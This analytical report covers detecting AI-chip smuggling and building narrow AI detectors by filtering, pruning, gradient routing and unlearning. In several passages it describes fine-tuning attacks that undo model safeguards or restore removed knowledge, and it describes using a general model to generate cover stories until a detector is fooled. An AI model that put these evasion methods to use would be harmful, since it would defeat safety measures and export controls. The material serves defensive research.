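The researchers made the estimate in two ways. In the first, they added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost nine-tenths of this total, so a mistake about either case would matter a lot. They then allowed for false or exaggerated allegations and for undiscovered smuggling.

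A rough calculation with middle values shows how much the estimate depends on the share of smuggling that investigators discover. Suppose that three-quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China. Adding the smaller cases gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Subtracting 20%, Epoch AI's typical allowance for inaccurate reports, leaves about 150,000. If investigators discover a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is about 610,000, not far from the 530,000 that Epoch AI's simulation gives for this method. The total is about 1.5 million if they discover 10% and about 190,000 if they discover 80%.

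Nobody has measured the discovery rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI chose a median of about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It gives the range as 10–80% in its main text but 10–60% in a footnote.

The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through these sellers and that buyers arrange the rest themselves. This gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents for the whole period, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

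To combine the methods, the researchers averaged random draws from the two sets of results, giving the first more weight. The combined range is narrower than either original. This is reasonable if the two methods' errors are independent, but both rely on press investigations and probably count some of the same chips, so the real uncertainty may be wider than the published range. Even the low end of that range would be a large trade.

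Discovering a shipment is also easier than stopping it. When investigators catch a repeat offender, they learn about earlier shipments that are already in China. Epoch AI's 25% is the share of shipments eventually discovered, so the share intercepted is presumably lower.

Inspectors would have to intercept shipments often to make smuggling unprofitable. In one case on Epoch AI's list, about 2,000 chips that the manufacturer priced at roughly $50 million sold for $103 million. Suppose one smuggler kept the whole difference and would lose only the goods if inspectors caught the shipment. In the inspection game, *b* = 53 and *f* = 50, so inspectors would have to intercept 53/103, or 51%, of such shipments. In another case, chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million, and the same calculation gives 22%. The threat of prison lowers both figures.

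### Following the buyers

One kind of detector searches trade, company and financial records for suspicious buyers. If a new company in Malaysia orders 10,000 chips, the detector can check who owns the company, who is paying, whether its directors ran other companies that vanished, and whether it has a building with enough electricity to run the chips.

Checking electricity use requires the least knowledge of people. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them at full power need 7 megawatts before cooling. If a site has imported that many but draws only 2 megawatts, most of them are switched off or somewhere else. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A detector could compare these two figures by simple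 division.

Smugglers can adapt to each of these checks. They can rent space in a real data centre until the chips arrive, appoint directors with clean records, or divide the purchase among several companies, as someone might split a DNA order. Some honest companies also look suspicious. A new cloud business has no history, may have foreign investors, and often has to order chips before its building is ready. To tell such a business from a front, the detector needs information on how companies normally finance and build data centres, and how a smuggler would imitate them.

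This supports premise 3, that the detector needs a model of people, more strongly than most of the DNA cases do. It also gives some support to premise 4, that such a model carries over to other threats, because money launderers and sanctions evaders also use shell companies and false invoices.

### Timing a chip's reply

Another kind of detector checks where the chip is rather than who bought it. GPS is poorly suited to this because its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre and an adversary can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out. Investigators could hide a tracker in a shipment, but it would stay with the packaging, and smugglers who relabel chips can also repack them.

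Supporters of location checks mostly favour timing a message. They would place trusted computers, called landmark servers, at known locations around the world. A typical check would go like this:

1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The landmark confirms that the signature came from that chip's key, and records how long the reply took.
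4. The landmark works out the greatest distance a signal could have covered in that time, and halves it.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond (ms). If the reply arrives after 8 ms, the signal covered at most 2,400 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,200 km of the landmark. Light in glass fibre covers about 200 km per ms, which reduces the maximum distance to 800 km.

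| Time for the round trip | Greatest distance at 300 km/ms | Greatest distance at 200 km/ms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 300 km | 200 km |
| 8 ms | 1,200 km | 800 km |
| 12 ms | 1,800 km | 1,200 km |
| 50 ms | 7,500 km | 5,000 km |
| 134 ms | Anywhere on Earth | 13,400 km |

A designer who wants proof should use the 300 km column, because a smuggler might send the signal partly by radio, which travels through air at almost the speed of light. The lower figures are safe only if the designer knows the whole route is fibre.

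For most purposes the detector does not need a precise location. Kuala Lumpur is about 1,900 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a chip that replies to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 12 ms cannot be in Hainan or mainland China, though it may no longer be in Malaysia. The check is harder near a border. Hanoi is only about 150 km from China, so a chip would have to reply to a landmark there within 1 ms, and its own calculation might take longer than that.

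Smugglers can delay a chip's reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but they can't make it look nearer, because a signal needs about 17 ms to travel from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen and back even at the speed of light. AI Frontiers notes that if smugglers slow every reply, the chip could appear to be almost anywhere in the world, which is itself suspicious.

Unintended delays are easier to deal with, because the landmark can send many messages and use the quickest reply. A busy network may slow some replies from a legitimate data centre, but one quick reply is enough to show that the chip was nearby at that moment.

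The check consists of a signature test and some arithmetic. It needs no adversary model and hardly any AI, and a thief who copied the software would gain almost nothing. Like other physical limits, it makes the owner's intentions matter less.

It also seems affordable. Transformer reports an estimate by Grunewald's organisation, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that the world would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Updating the chips' built-in software might cost less than $1 million. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, using rented Google servers as landmarks.

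### The secret key

The check locates whatever holds the secret key. If smugglers could copy the key to an ordinary computer in Malaysia, that computer could reply while the chip worked in China. The specification should therefore state the assumption that nobody can copy the key or use it without the chip. Forwarding the landmark's messages to China would not help the smugglers, because forwarding takes time.

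James Petrie, a chip-security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the key is on the same piece of silicon as the processor. Smugglers therefore can't take the chip without the key. Extracting the key would require highly specialised tools, which a government that badly wanted the chips might have. If each chip has its own key, a laboratory that takes a week to extract one gains little. A software flaw that revealed keys over the internet would be far worse, because smugglers could use it on thousands of chips.

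Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, is a small program on the customer's server that collects information about the chips and sends it to a service Nvidia runs, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. The tool contains no GPS device or remote off switch. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it also uses communication delays to estimate location.

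However, the customer controls the server, and a dishonest customer could alter what an ordinary program reports. The tool's results are good evidence in that case only to the extent that they rely on signed replies from the chip and on timing by someone else's computer.

### Chips that stop responding

A smuggler who can't fake a chip's location can disconnect it. But chips also stop responding when they break, when a network fails, or when the owner puts them in storage. Suppose a country has 200,000 chips and 1% of them are offline for these reasons. If smugglers take another 500 to China, 2,500 chips are offline, and one in five of them was smuggled. An inspector will know where to go if all 500 vanish from one building, but if the smugglers take ten a week from many buildings, the losses will look like ordinary breakdowns.

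A broader AI could study the owners and guess which reported breakdowns are false. A different rule would probably work better. Once a chip had been silent for 30 days, its owner would have to reconnect it or show it to an inspector, and an owner who could do neither would be barred from buying more chips. The detector would then only have to count days. Congress simplified the banks' task in a similar way when it made structuring a crime.

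The rule needs inspectors, and both AI Frontiers and Transformer describe BIS as badly short of money. The location check at least shows inspectors which buildings to visit. It can also make visits harder to stage, because imitation chips and chips borrowed for the day will fail if each chip has to sign a new message while the inspector watches. Broken chips can't sign, so owners may still claim that missing chips burned in a fire. Inspectors would have to ask for the remains and decide whether they are genuine.

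A chip could also be designed to shut itself down when it leaves an approved area or goes too long without a check. A smuggled chip would then be useless even if no inspector found it. According to AI Frontiers, making this secure might take more extensive changes to the chips. Nvidia objects that hackers could exploit such a feature, and said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

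The objection is strong against automatic shutdown, since a single error could stop an honest customer's entire data centre. It is much weaker against a location check, which is permitted to observe a chip but not to turn it off.

### Chips that never move

A Chinese company can also rent time over the internet on a chip that stays in Malaysia. The location check will correctly place the chip in Malaysia but will not detect the rental. Epoch AI leaves such rentals out of its estimate because US rules generally allowed them. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that the rules did not cover providing computing capacity, since the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology.

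Since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule has required a company to get a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that they are going to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA gives this limit as about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The rule also covers subsidiaries of Chinese parents and companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo.

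Like the $10,000 limit for cash, this limit gives people a reason to split their orders. A Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of ten data centres. But the rule adds together the chips in data centres that are linked to share work. If the ten are not linked, their chips are much less useful for training one large model, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange results. The customer loses less by splitting if it only wants to run finished models for many separate users.

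Hidden ownership is a bigger difficulty. A customer in Singapore may have Chinese owners behind two or three other companies, and no physical measurement will reveal them, so the detector must go back to company records. The rule makes this easier by shifting the burden of proof. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters are expected to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead. The detector can flag missing documents without determining why they are missing.

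False documents are harder to detect. A language model could compare them across several languages and company registers faster than a clerk, but it would also have a wide capability scope. If none of the documents name the real owner, a more intelligent model won't find the name in them either. An investigator who can question the directors or demand bank records has a better chance of identifying the owner.

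The rule also exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows its visitors. Somebody therefore has to find out what the chips are calculating. The location check can't help with this because, according to its supporters, it reveals nothing about the customer's work. Auditors could inspect the work, but that would give them access to trade secrets. The government could instead end the exemption, which would keep the detector simpler but burden honest retailers.

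### When the rules change

A detector for smuggled chips also has to cope with changes in government rules. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with US export rules for China, but the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for it in April 2025. The department lifted the restriction in July, and China then restricted imports of the chip. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips during those few months.

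The November 2026 rule also requires a licence for advanced chips entering Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless they are going to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the exporter reports the sale. Two identical racks in the same Malaysian building can therefore have different licence requirements.

The designer can keep the measurement (for example, that a chip is within 1,200 km of Kuala Lumpur) separate from a table of rules that lists chip models, countries, owners and dates. When BIS changes a rule, an official updates the table and the measurement stays the same, so the change doesn't require a more intelligent detector.

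A detector trained on past cases is harder to correct. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS now maintains that its rules have prohibited renting such chips to Chinese companies since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about earlier deployments contestable. If BIS is right, many transactions that a company had recorded as lawful were violations, and a model trained on those records learned to classify violations as lawful. The company would have to relabel the cases and retrain the model, perhaps before any court has settled the dispute.

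Officials also have to decide what the controls are for. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the United States has not settled what final result it wants from them or how to measure success. A designer can test whether a detector meets a mandate to keep Blackwell chips out of China, but a mandate to keep China behind in AI would make almost everything that Chinese companies do relevant to the detector.

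### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's change of position

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House. The act would have the Commerce Department require that exported AI chips be trackable. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

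The industry resisted at first. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a claim by Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the House bill, that Nvidia's representatives told him privately they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm Foster's account.

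On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia will inspect sites after delivery but has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. The announcement makes it hard to keep arguing that tracking is infeasible, but it does not show that the tool would catch someone trying to defeat it.

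The Act was close to becoming law in early December. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December the last of the congressional leaders whose approval the Act needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but had not yet passed this one. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The administration still allowed H200 sales case by case, though Nvidia said it had stopped making the chip.

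Much will depend on how the Commerce Department carries out the Chip Security Act. As drafted, the Act would allow facility inspections, statements from companies or signals from the chips. Eastland likewise describes a choice between tracking locations and monitoring inventories. A front company can sign a false statement as easily as a false order form, so a system that relied on statements would still have to judge who was lying. If the department requires signed and timed replies from the chips, smugglers will have to copy a key, disconnect the chips or rent them where they are.

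## Building a narrow detector when the best models are general

A simple program can count the days since a chip last replied, but it can't judge whether a company's account of its owners is plausible. A detector that needs that kind of judgement has to get it from a trained model, and the best models are general. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) points out that the models best at mathematics and coding can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking. Even developers who want a model for one field usually take a general-purpose model and train it further on that field.

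The easiest option is to instruct an existing general-purpose model to examine one kind of case. This leaves its capability scope unchanged. Its developer can train it to refuse harmful requests, but it keeps the ability to carry them out. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers with a copy of a model can consistently undo existing safeguards with at most several hundred steps of further training (a step is one small adjustment to the model).

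A designer can make the model itself narrower by training it only on the detector's task, cutting a general model down to what the task needs, or keeping dangerous knowledge out of an otherwise general model.

### Training on the narrow task alone

A bank could train a network to distinguish accounts that investigators had confirmed as structuring from honest ones. The network would have no opportunity to learn chemistry. This kind of training works for some tasks. Michaud and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which don't need training on a broad body of text, but their experiments show that narrow training can fail badly for other tasks.

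The experiment used an artificial puzzle in which a network receives a row of 0s and 1s. The first few digits, called control bits, select some of the remaining digits, called task bits. The network must answer whether the selected task bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. Nobody tells it which task bits each control bit selects, so it has to learn this from examples with correct answers.

Suppose there are two control bits and six task bits. The first control bit selects positions 1 and 4, and the second selects positions 2 and 5. If the task bits are 1 0 1 1 1 0, the answers are:

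| Control bits | Positions that count | Number of 1s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 | 1 and 4 | 2 | Even |
| 0 1 | 2 and 5 | 1 | Odd |
| 1 1 | 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 3 | Odd |

The last row is a composite task. A network can solve it either by counting over all four positions or by combining the answers to the two simpler tasks, since an even number plus an odd number is odd.

The main experiment used 64 task bits and four control bits, each of which selected four task bits. In the composite task, all four control bits were on, so the answer depended on 16 task bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples. They trained another 40 on an equal mixture of the composite task and its four component tasks. Of these, 27 learned the composite task within that limit, usually within 200 million examples. Only a fifth of those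 examples were of the composite task, so a typical successful network needed no more than about 40 million composite examples.

The composite task is so hard to learn on its own because partial progress doesn't improve accuracy. A network that has found 15 of the 16 digits still answers correctly only half the time. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. When the training mixture includes the component tasks, a network can find each group of four and then combine the results.

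The networks above had two hidden layers, so they could do the combining in a separate stage. Networks with only one hidden layer learned more slowly from the same mixture, and 19 of 40 succeeded. They still did better than the two-layer networks trained on the composite task alone, so the mixture must also help in a way that doesn't require a separate stage.

Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle fairly contrived and say it is unclear how strong such effects are in real tasks. Most detection tasks reward partial learning more than the puzzle does. A fraud detector that has learned half of what matters will catch some fraud, and training can improve it from there.

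The broad training in this experiment added only four tasks, each of which was part of the task that mattered. A bank could do something similar by first training its detector to match names to people, estimate a shop's daily takings, and recognise accounts under common control. The detector's capability scope would include these skills but still no chemistry. But the bank's engineers would have to know what the component skills are. Training on an enormous body of text probably supplies many that nobody would think to list, and Michaud and colleagues suggest that this may be partly why general models do so well at narrow jobs.

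When labelled examples are plentiful, a narrow model can beat a broader one. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) needed a classifier to mark the medical words in a text. They trained two small models, with 122 million parameters in total, from scratch on educational web pages. A classifier built on the pair scored 0.88 on a test where 1 is perfect, while one built on a ready-made model with 395 million parameters scored 0.81.

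However, Rathi and Radford used much larger general models to help produce the training labels. Broad capability was therefore used at design time rather than in operation, as it was with Drexler's red team. A customs agency could also use a general model to label past shipments, but it could not be sure that the labels were right for a kind of evasion that nobody had yet discovered.

### Cutting a narrow system out of a broad one

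If a narrow skill requires broad training, a designer can train a general model and then keep only that skill. Pruning does this by deleting parts of the network, such as neurons, which are units that each combine many inputs into one number. Distillation trains a new network, usually a smaller one, to copy the general model's answers on the narrow task. Pruning would be easy if each skill had its own neurons.

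Michaud and colleagues tested this on networks that had learned two separate families of the parity puzzle, each with three component tasks and their composite. To keep one composite task and remove the other, they disabled each neuron in turn, measured how much the error on the wanted task changed, and then deleted the neurons that changed it least. Performance on the wanted task soon fell, but 1,000 steps of further training could often restore it.

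However, a little further training could often also restore part of the unwanted skill. The two skills were entangled because some neurons mattered for both. How entangled they were depended on the random starting point of training, and in some networks pruning did remove the unwanted skill for good. A designer using this method would have to check each network separately.

A sparsity penalty gave better results. The researchers trained the network on the wanted task for another 10,000 steps while adding a charge for every neuron in use. Training minimised

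error on the wanted task + λ × (sum of the sizes of all the neurons)

where a neuron's size is the square root of the sum of its squared parameters, and λ sets how heavy the charge is. A neuron that does nothing for the wanted task adds to the charge without reducing the error, so training shrinks it towards zero. Afterwards, Michaud and colleagues could delete more neurons without harming the wanted skill, and they couldn't recover the unwanted one at any level of pruning.

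They also tried more natural tasks. They reduced a network that recognised all ten handwritten digits to one that recognised only the even ones. To reach 97% accuracy, the pruned networks needed fewer neurons and less data than networks trained from scratch or by distillation.

Next they took Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model from Meta with about a billion parameters, and tried to narrow it to predicting Python code. Pruning and retraining again used data more efficiently than distillation or training from scratch. But after moderate retraining, a model that had lost random parts did about as well as one that had lost the parts that seemed least important for Python. In one comparison, the carefully pruned model had returned to the original model's error of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned model had an error of 1.301.

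If Python had its own set of neurons and the importance scores had identified them, random deletion should have done more lasting damage. The skill may have been spread over most of the network, or the scores may have been poor. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their pruning method was simple and that a more sophisticated one might separate skills better.

They also did not test the pruned digit and language models outside their narrow tasks. The Python specialist may have lost its knowledge of Roman history, or it may have kept enough for someone to restore the rest with little effort. These experiments are good evidence that pruning can produce an efficient specialist. But only the parity experiments measured whether the other skills were lost, so a designer shouldn't assume that a pruned model is narrow because it is small.

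### Withholding the knowledge

A developer can keep a model general but withhold the knowledge that would make it dangerous, instead of removing everything except one skill. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist. One version of the filter discarded every document the program flagged, about 8% of those in the main stage of training. Another used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the final stage and keep the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

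The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats. They scored no better than chance on a version of the test that prevented them from comparing the possible answers. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities.

They then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text (a token is a word or part of one). The models still did poorly after 10,000 steps, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. This is a small attack in absolute terms, because 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the original training text. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more, but they think good data may be harder to obtain than computing power. They took their attack data from datasets and tests that other researchers had spent over $200,000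 making, and those covered fairly harmless stand-ins for the dangerous material.

Filtering does not prevent a model from using knowledge supplied with a question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave models the relevant abstract with each question in an "open-book" test. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, largely prevented the models from using the abstracts. But none of the defences withstood an attack that combined further training with access to the abstracts.

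Rathi and Radford filtered more precisely. They removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for something dangerous, while trying to keep the related knowledge of biology. They deleted individual tokens instead of whole documents, because an article about something else can contain a few medical phrases. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, this worsened performance on medical text as much as cutting training compute about 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for deleting whole documents. The models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost only a little ability in biology.

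The gap between filtered and unfiltered models also grew with model size. This is encouraging for a detector that needs a large model, although the largest models tested were still small compared with the best general models.

### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Developers must label text accurately to filter it accurately, and training a separate model for every combination of permitted subjects would be very expensive. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to choose which part of a network learns what. Each training example normally adjusts the whole network, but with gradient routing, examples from a chosen subject mainly adjust a reserved part, which the developer can delete later.

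In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a stricter version on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology, including 64 of its 4,096 neurons, and set that part to zero after training. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took 350 steps of further training, compared with 50 after an ordinary unlearning method, which tries to erase a subject from a finished model.

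Those 350 steps used 92 million tokens of biology, about two-thirds as many as the original training data contained, so the attacker came fairly close to teaching the subject from scratch. The drawback was that the model needed 5–6% more computing power to reach the same general ability.

The method also worked when some of the labels were missing. In another test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish, it was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million tokens of Spanish. Once the reserved part begins to specialise in a subject, even unlabelled examples of that subject mostly adjust that part.

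Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, applied the idea to several subjects at once by giving an 800-million-parameter model a small extra module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They could then leave out different modules to get five versions with different knowledge from one training run, which used a fifth as much compute as training five filtered models.

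This removed the subjects about as well as filtering did and was harder to reverse than ordinary unlearning. But the attack used only about half a million tokens, so it was a much weaker test than the one O'Brien and colleagues ran. Roland and colleagues say an attacker with substantially more data or computing power should expect to recover part of the knowledge.

A DNA company could give its screening team the version with the virology module and everyone else a version without it. The company has to delete the module from the other copies to reduce their capability scope, because a thief can switch a disabled module back on.

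### Unlearning, then distilling

Many designers will start from a finished general model, when it is too late for filtering. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that helps explain why ordinary unlearning is so easy to reverse. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they adjusted the bilingual model until its answers almost exactly matched those of the English-only model, even on Korean text. When they then trained both models on Korean, the adjusted one learned it much faster.

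They also trained a new network, starting from random parameters, to copy the English-only model. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The adjusted model had a different capability scope from the new network, since a modest amount of training could teach it Korean. But the two gave nearly the same answers, so an inspector who looked only at the answers would have missed the difference.

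Lee and colleagues use this to make unlearning last. They first suppress the unwanted knowledge with an ordinary method and then distil the model into a new network, which copies its behaviour without inheriting what remains of the knowledge. To save computing power, they can damage the old network instead of starting with a new one:

new parameters = (1 − α) × old parameters + αβ × random noise

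With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = 1 and β = 1 the network starts from scratch. Distillation then repairs the damage. A higher α generally makes the removed knowledge harder to restore, but the repair takes more computing power. In the tests on languages and arithmetic, removal at the strongest setting was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% as much computing power as retraining and required labels for only 0.01% of the data.

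The results were weaker for Gemma-2-2B, an existing general model from Google. Lee and colleagues made its knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons harder to restore, but its score on a broad knowledge test fell by an average of 4.88%, and some other methods made a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that the repair was too short, because it used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

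These findings also affect the choice between pruning and distillation. A pruned network keeps many of the general model's parameters, so it may keep remnants of unwanted skills, while a distilled network can start with none of those parameters. Michaud and colleagues found pruning more efficient, but a designer who cares mainly about limiting what the network can do might prefer distillation. Neither group compared how much ability the two methods leave outside the narrow task.

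### A general learner without dangerous content

Drexler proposes developing general learners without problematic content. This is possible in principle because, he argues, the ability to learn is separable from competence, so a system might be able to learn almost any subject and yet know very little. A government could give one copy of such a learner the knowledge to screen DNA orders and another the knowledge to examine chip sales, and neither copy would contain the other's knowledge.

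The filtering experiments are evidence that a model can stay generally capable while lacking knowledge of one subject. However, the experiments only filtered subjects that people write about in recognisable documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of its training text. They don't expect it to work for general tendencies, such as producing toxic language, because these don't require precise knowledge.

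Planning to smuggle chips falls in between. It takes some specialized knowledge, such as which inspectors visit which sites, but mostly ordinary knowledge of companies, shipping and paperwork. If a developer filtered all of that out, the detector couldn't process basic documents such as invoices.

In a smaller experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models on children's stories but withheld those about deadlines. The filtered model still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model does after 65% of its training, presumably because it could learn most of the same language and behaviour from other stories. People also lie and make plans in nearly every kind of writing, so withholding books about crime would probably still leave a model with a good deal of knowledge about criminals.

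Drexler's learner also has a wide capability scope if adding a new subject takes much less work than building a new system. This matters more if a thief can get the missing content. Good data on making pathogens may be expensive and hard to find. Money-laundering methods are much easier to find because bank examiners publish a manual describing them.

### Recognising a crime without being able to plan one

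Ideally, a detector could recognise a crime without being able to plan one. Rathi and Radford came close to testing this with their medical models. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to tell medical text from other text. It did only slightly worse with the filtered models than with the unfiltered ones, and the difference shrank as the models grew. A model can therefore be nearly useless at medicine and still contain enough information to identify medical text.

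The filtered models did much worse when the classifier had to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think the models were mainly separating text like their training data from text unlike it. That distinction is enough to make a model refuse a whole subject. When they trained the models to refuse medical questions, those with the medical tokens removed refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, and didn't refuse other questions notably more often.

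Most detectors have to make finer distinctions. Suppose a DNA company has 50,000 written explanations from customers, of which 1,000 involve viruses and one is dangerous. A model without knowledge of virology could probably pick out the 1,000. It would have trouble telling a vaccine project from an attempt to make a virus more infectious, because both would be unfamiliar. The model would save a human virologist from reading 49,000 explanations, but the virologist would still have to find the dangerous one among the remaining 1,000.

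Even this first step might fail with smugglers, because a good cover story contains nothing unfamiliar. A front company's order for 10,000 chips reads like an order from a new cloud business. A detector that relies on unfamiliar text will catch people who mention the forbidden subject, but smugglers have good reason not to mention it.

Some of the knowledge needed for recognition can stay outside the model, as it does when a DNA company compares orders with an encrypted list. The open-book results suggest a more flexible arrangement, in which investigators write descriptions of known smuggling schemes and a model without that knowledge compares each sale with them. The investigators could lock the descriptions away or update them without retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that a provider could give a model access to sensitive databases only when it is working for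 trusted users.

This would work best for schemes that resemble one in the file. To recognise a scheme that nobody has described, the model would have to work out what a set of ordinary purchases might be for, which is much closer to planning. None of these experiments removed a model's ability to plan and then tested whether it could recognise a new plan.

A model that can only recognise crimes may also help someone plan one, just as a predictor of toxins may help someone design one. A thief with a copy of the detector could have a general-purpose model write cover stories and keep the ones the detector doesn't flag. If one story in 500 passes, the thief will need 500 attempts on average, which software can make in an afternoon. The designer can reduce this risk by keeping the detector on a secure server and limiting how many cases each customer can submit.

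### Many circuits or one algorithm

Michaud and colleagues describe two views of intelligence that lead to different expectations about narrow AI. A general model might be a large collection of separate circuits that each perform a particular kind of task, or its abilities might come from a single algorithm that it applies to everything.

If general models are collections of circuits, a designer should in principle be able to transfer the relevant ones to a small network and get a specialist as competent as the original. Entangled skills would then be an engineering problem that better training might solve, as the sparsity penalty did for the parity networks. If general models instead rely on a single algorithm, a narrow system as strong as a general one could be very hard to build, because the same algorithm would make the model good at the narrow task and at everything else. Filtering could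 remove facts from such a model but not its ability to reason about them.

The experiments give some support to both views. Developers can confine knowledge of biology or Spanish to a small part of a network and delete it, as one would expect if that knowledge had its own circuits. But the filtered models could use biological facts as soon as someone supplied them, so filtering out the facts had not removed the ability to apply them. The random pruning of Llama fits either view, because circuits spread thinly across a network might also recover from random damage.

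The two views also differ on premise 4, that the ability to model people carries over from one threat to another. If a model predicts smugglers with circuits it uses for little else, a designer could keep those and discard the ones for predicting everyone else. If it uses a general ability to work out what people are trying to do, a detector that can predict new smuggling methods will probably also be good at predicting what tax cheats or political opponents will do, once it has the facts about them.

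## Updating the detector as adversaries change tactics

A detector that is narrow when it goes into service can be much broader three years later, because its owners will change it whenever smugglers or launderers find a way around it. For example, a customs agency's chip detector might start as a single rule, which flags any company less than a year old that orders more than 1,000 AI chips.

Smugglers respond by ordering 900, so the agency adds a rule that totals the orders of companies at the same address. Once it has enough confirmed cases, it trains a small model and retrains it every few months. When smugglers move to older companies with separate offices, the agency gives the detector payment records and electricity bills. Some of the remaining cases depend on whether a company's account of its owners makes sense, so the agency switches to a general-purpose model that can read the documents.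 Finally, when the staff can't keep up, the agency lets the detector revise itself.

| Update | What usually prompts it | What widens | Sign that it has crossed a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a rule | A trick that investigators have identified | Very little | Applying the rule takes judgement, as in "unless the explanation is plausible" |
| Retrain on new cases | More misses or false alarms | Knowledge of this kind of violation | The new cases come from outside the mandate, such as tax fraud |
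| Read more kinds of data | Misses that another record would have exposed | Authority, and knowledge of ordinary life | The detector can report on people who have never bought a chip |
| Switch to a general-purpose model | Cases that depend on documents, or a lower price | Knowledge and problem-solving | A new instruction is enough to give it a different task |
| Let the detector revise itself | Staff can't keep up | Authority over its own behaviour | Nobody can say who approved the version that made a decision |

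Only the switch to a general-purpose model adds much problem-solving ability. An agency does not have to make the updates in this order. It could let a small model revise itself, or buy a general-purpose model on the first day. The switch also creates a security risk, because people constantly look for ways around the safeguards on general-purpose models.

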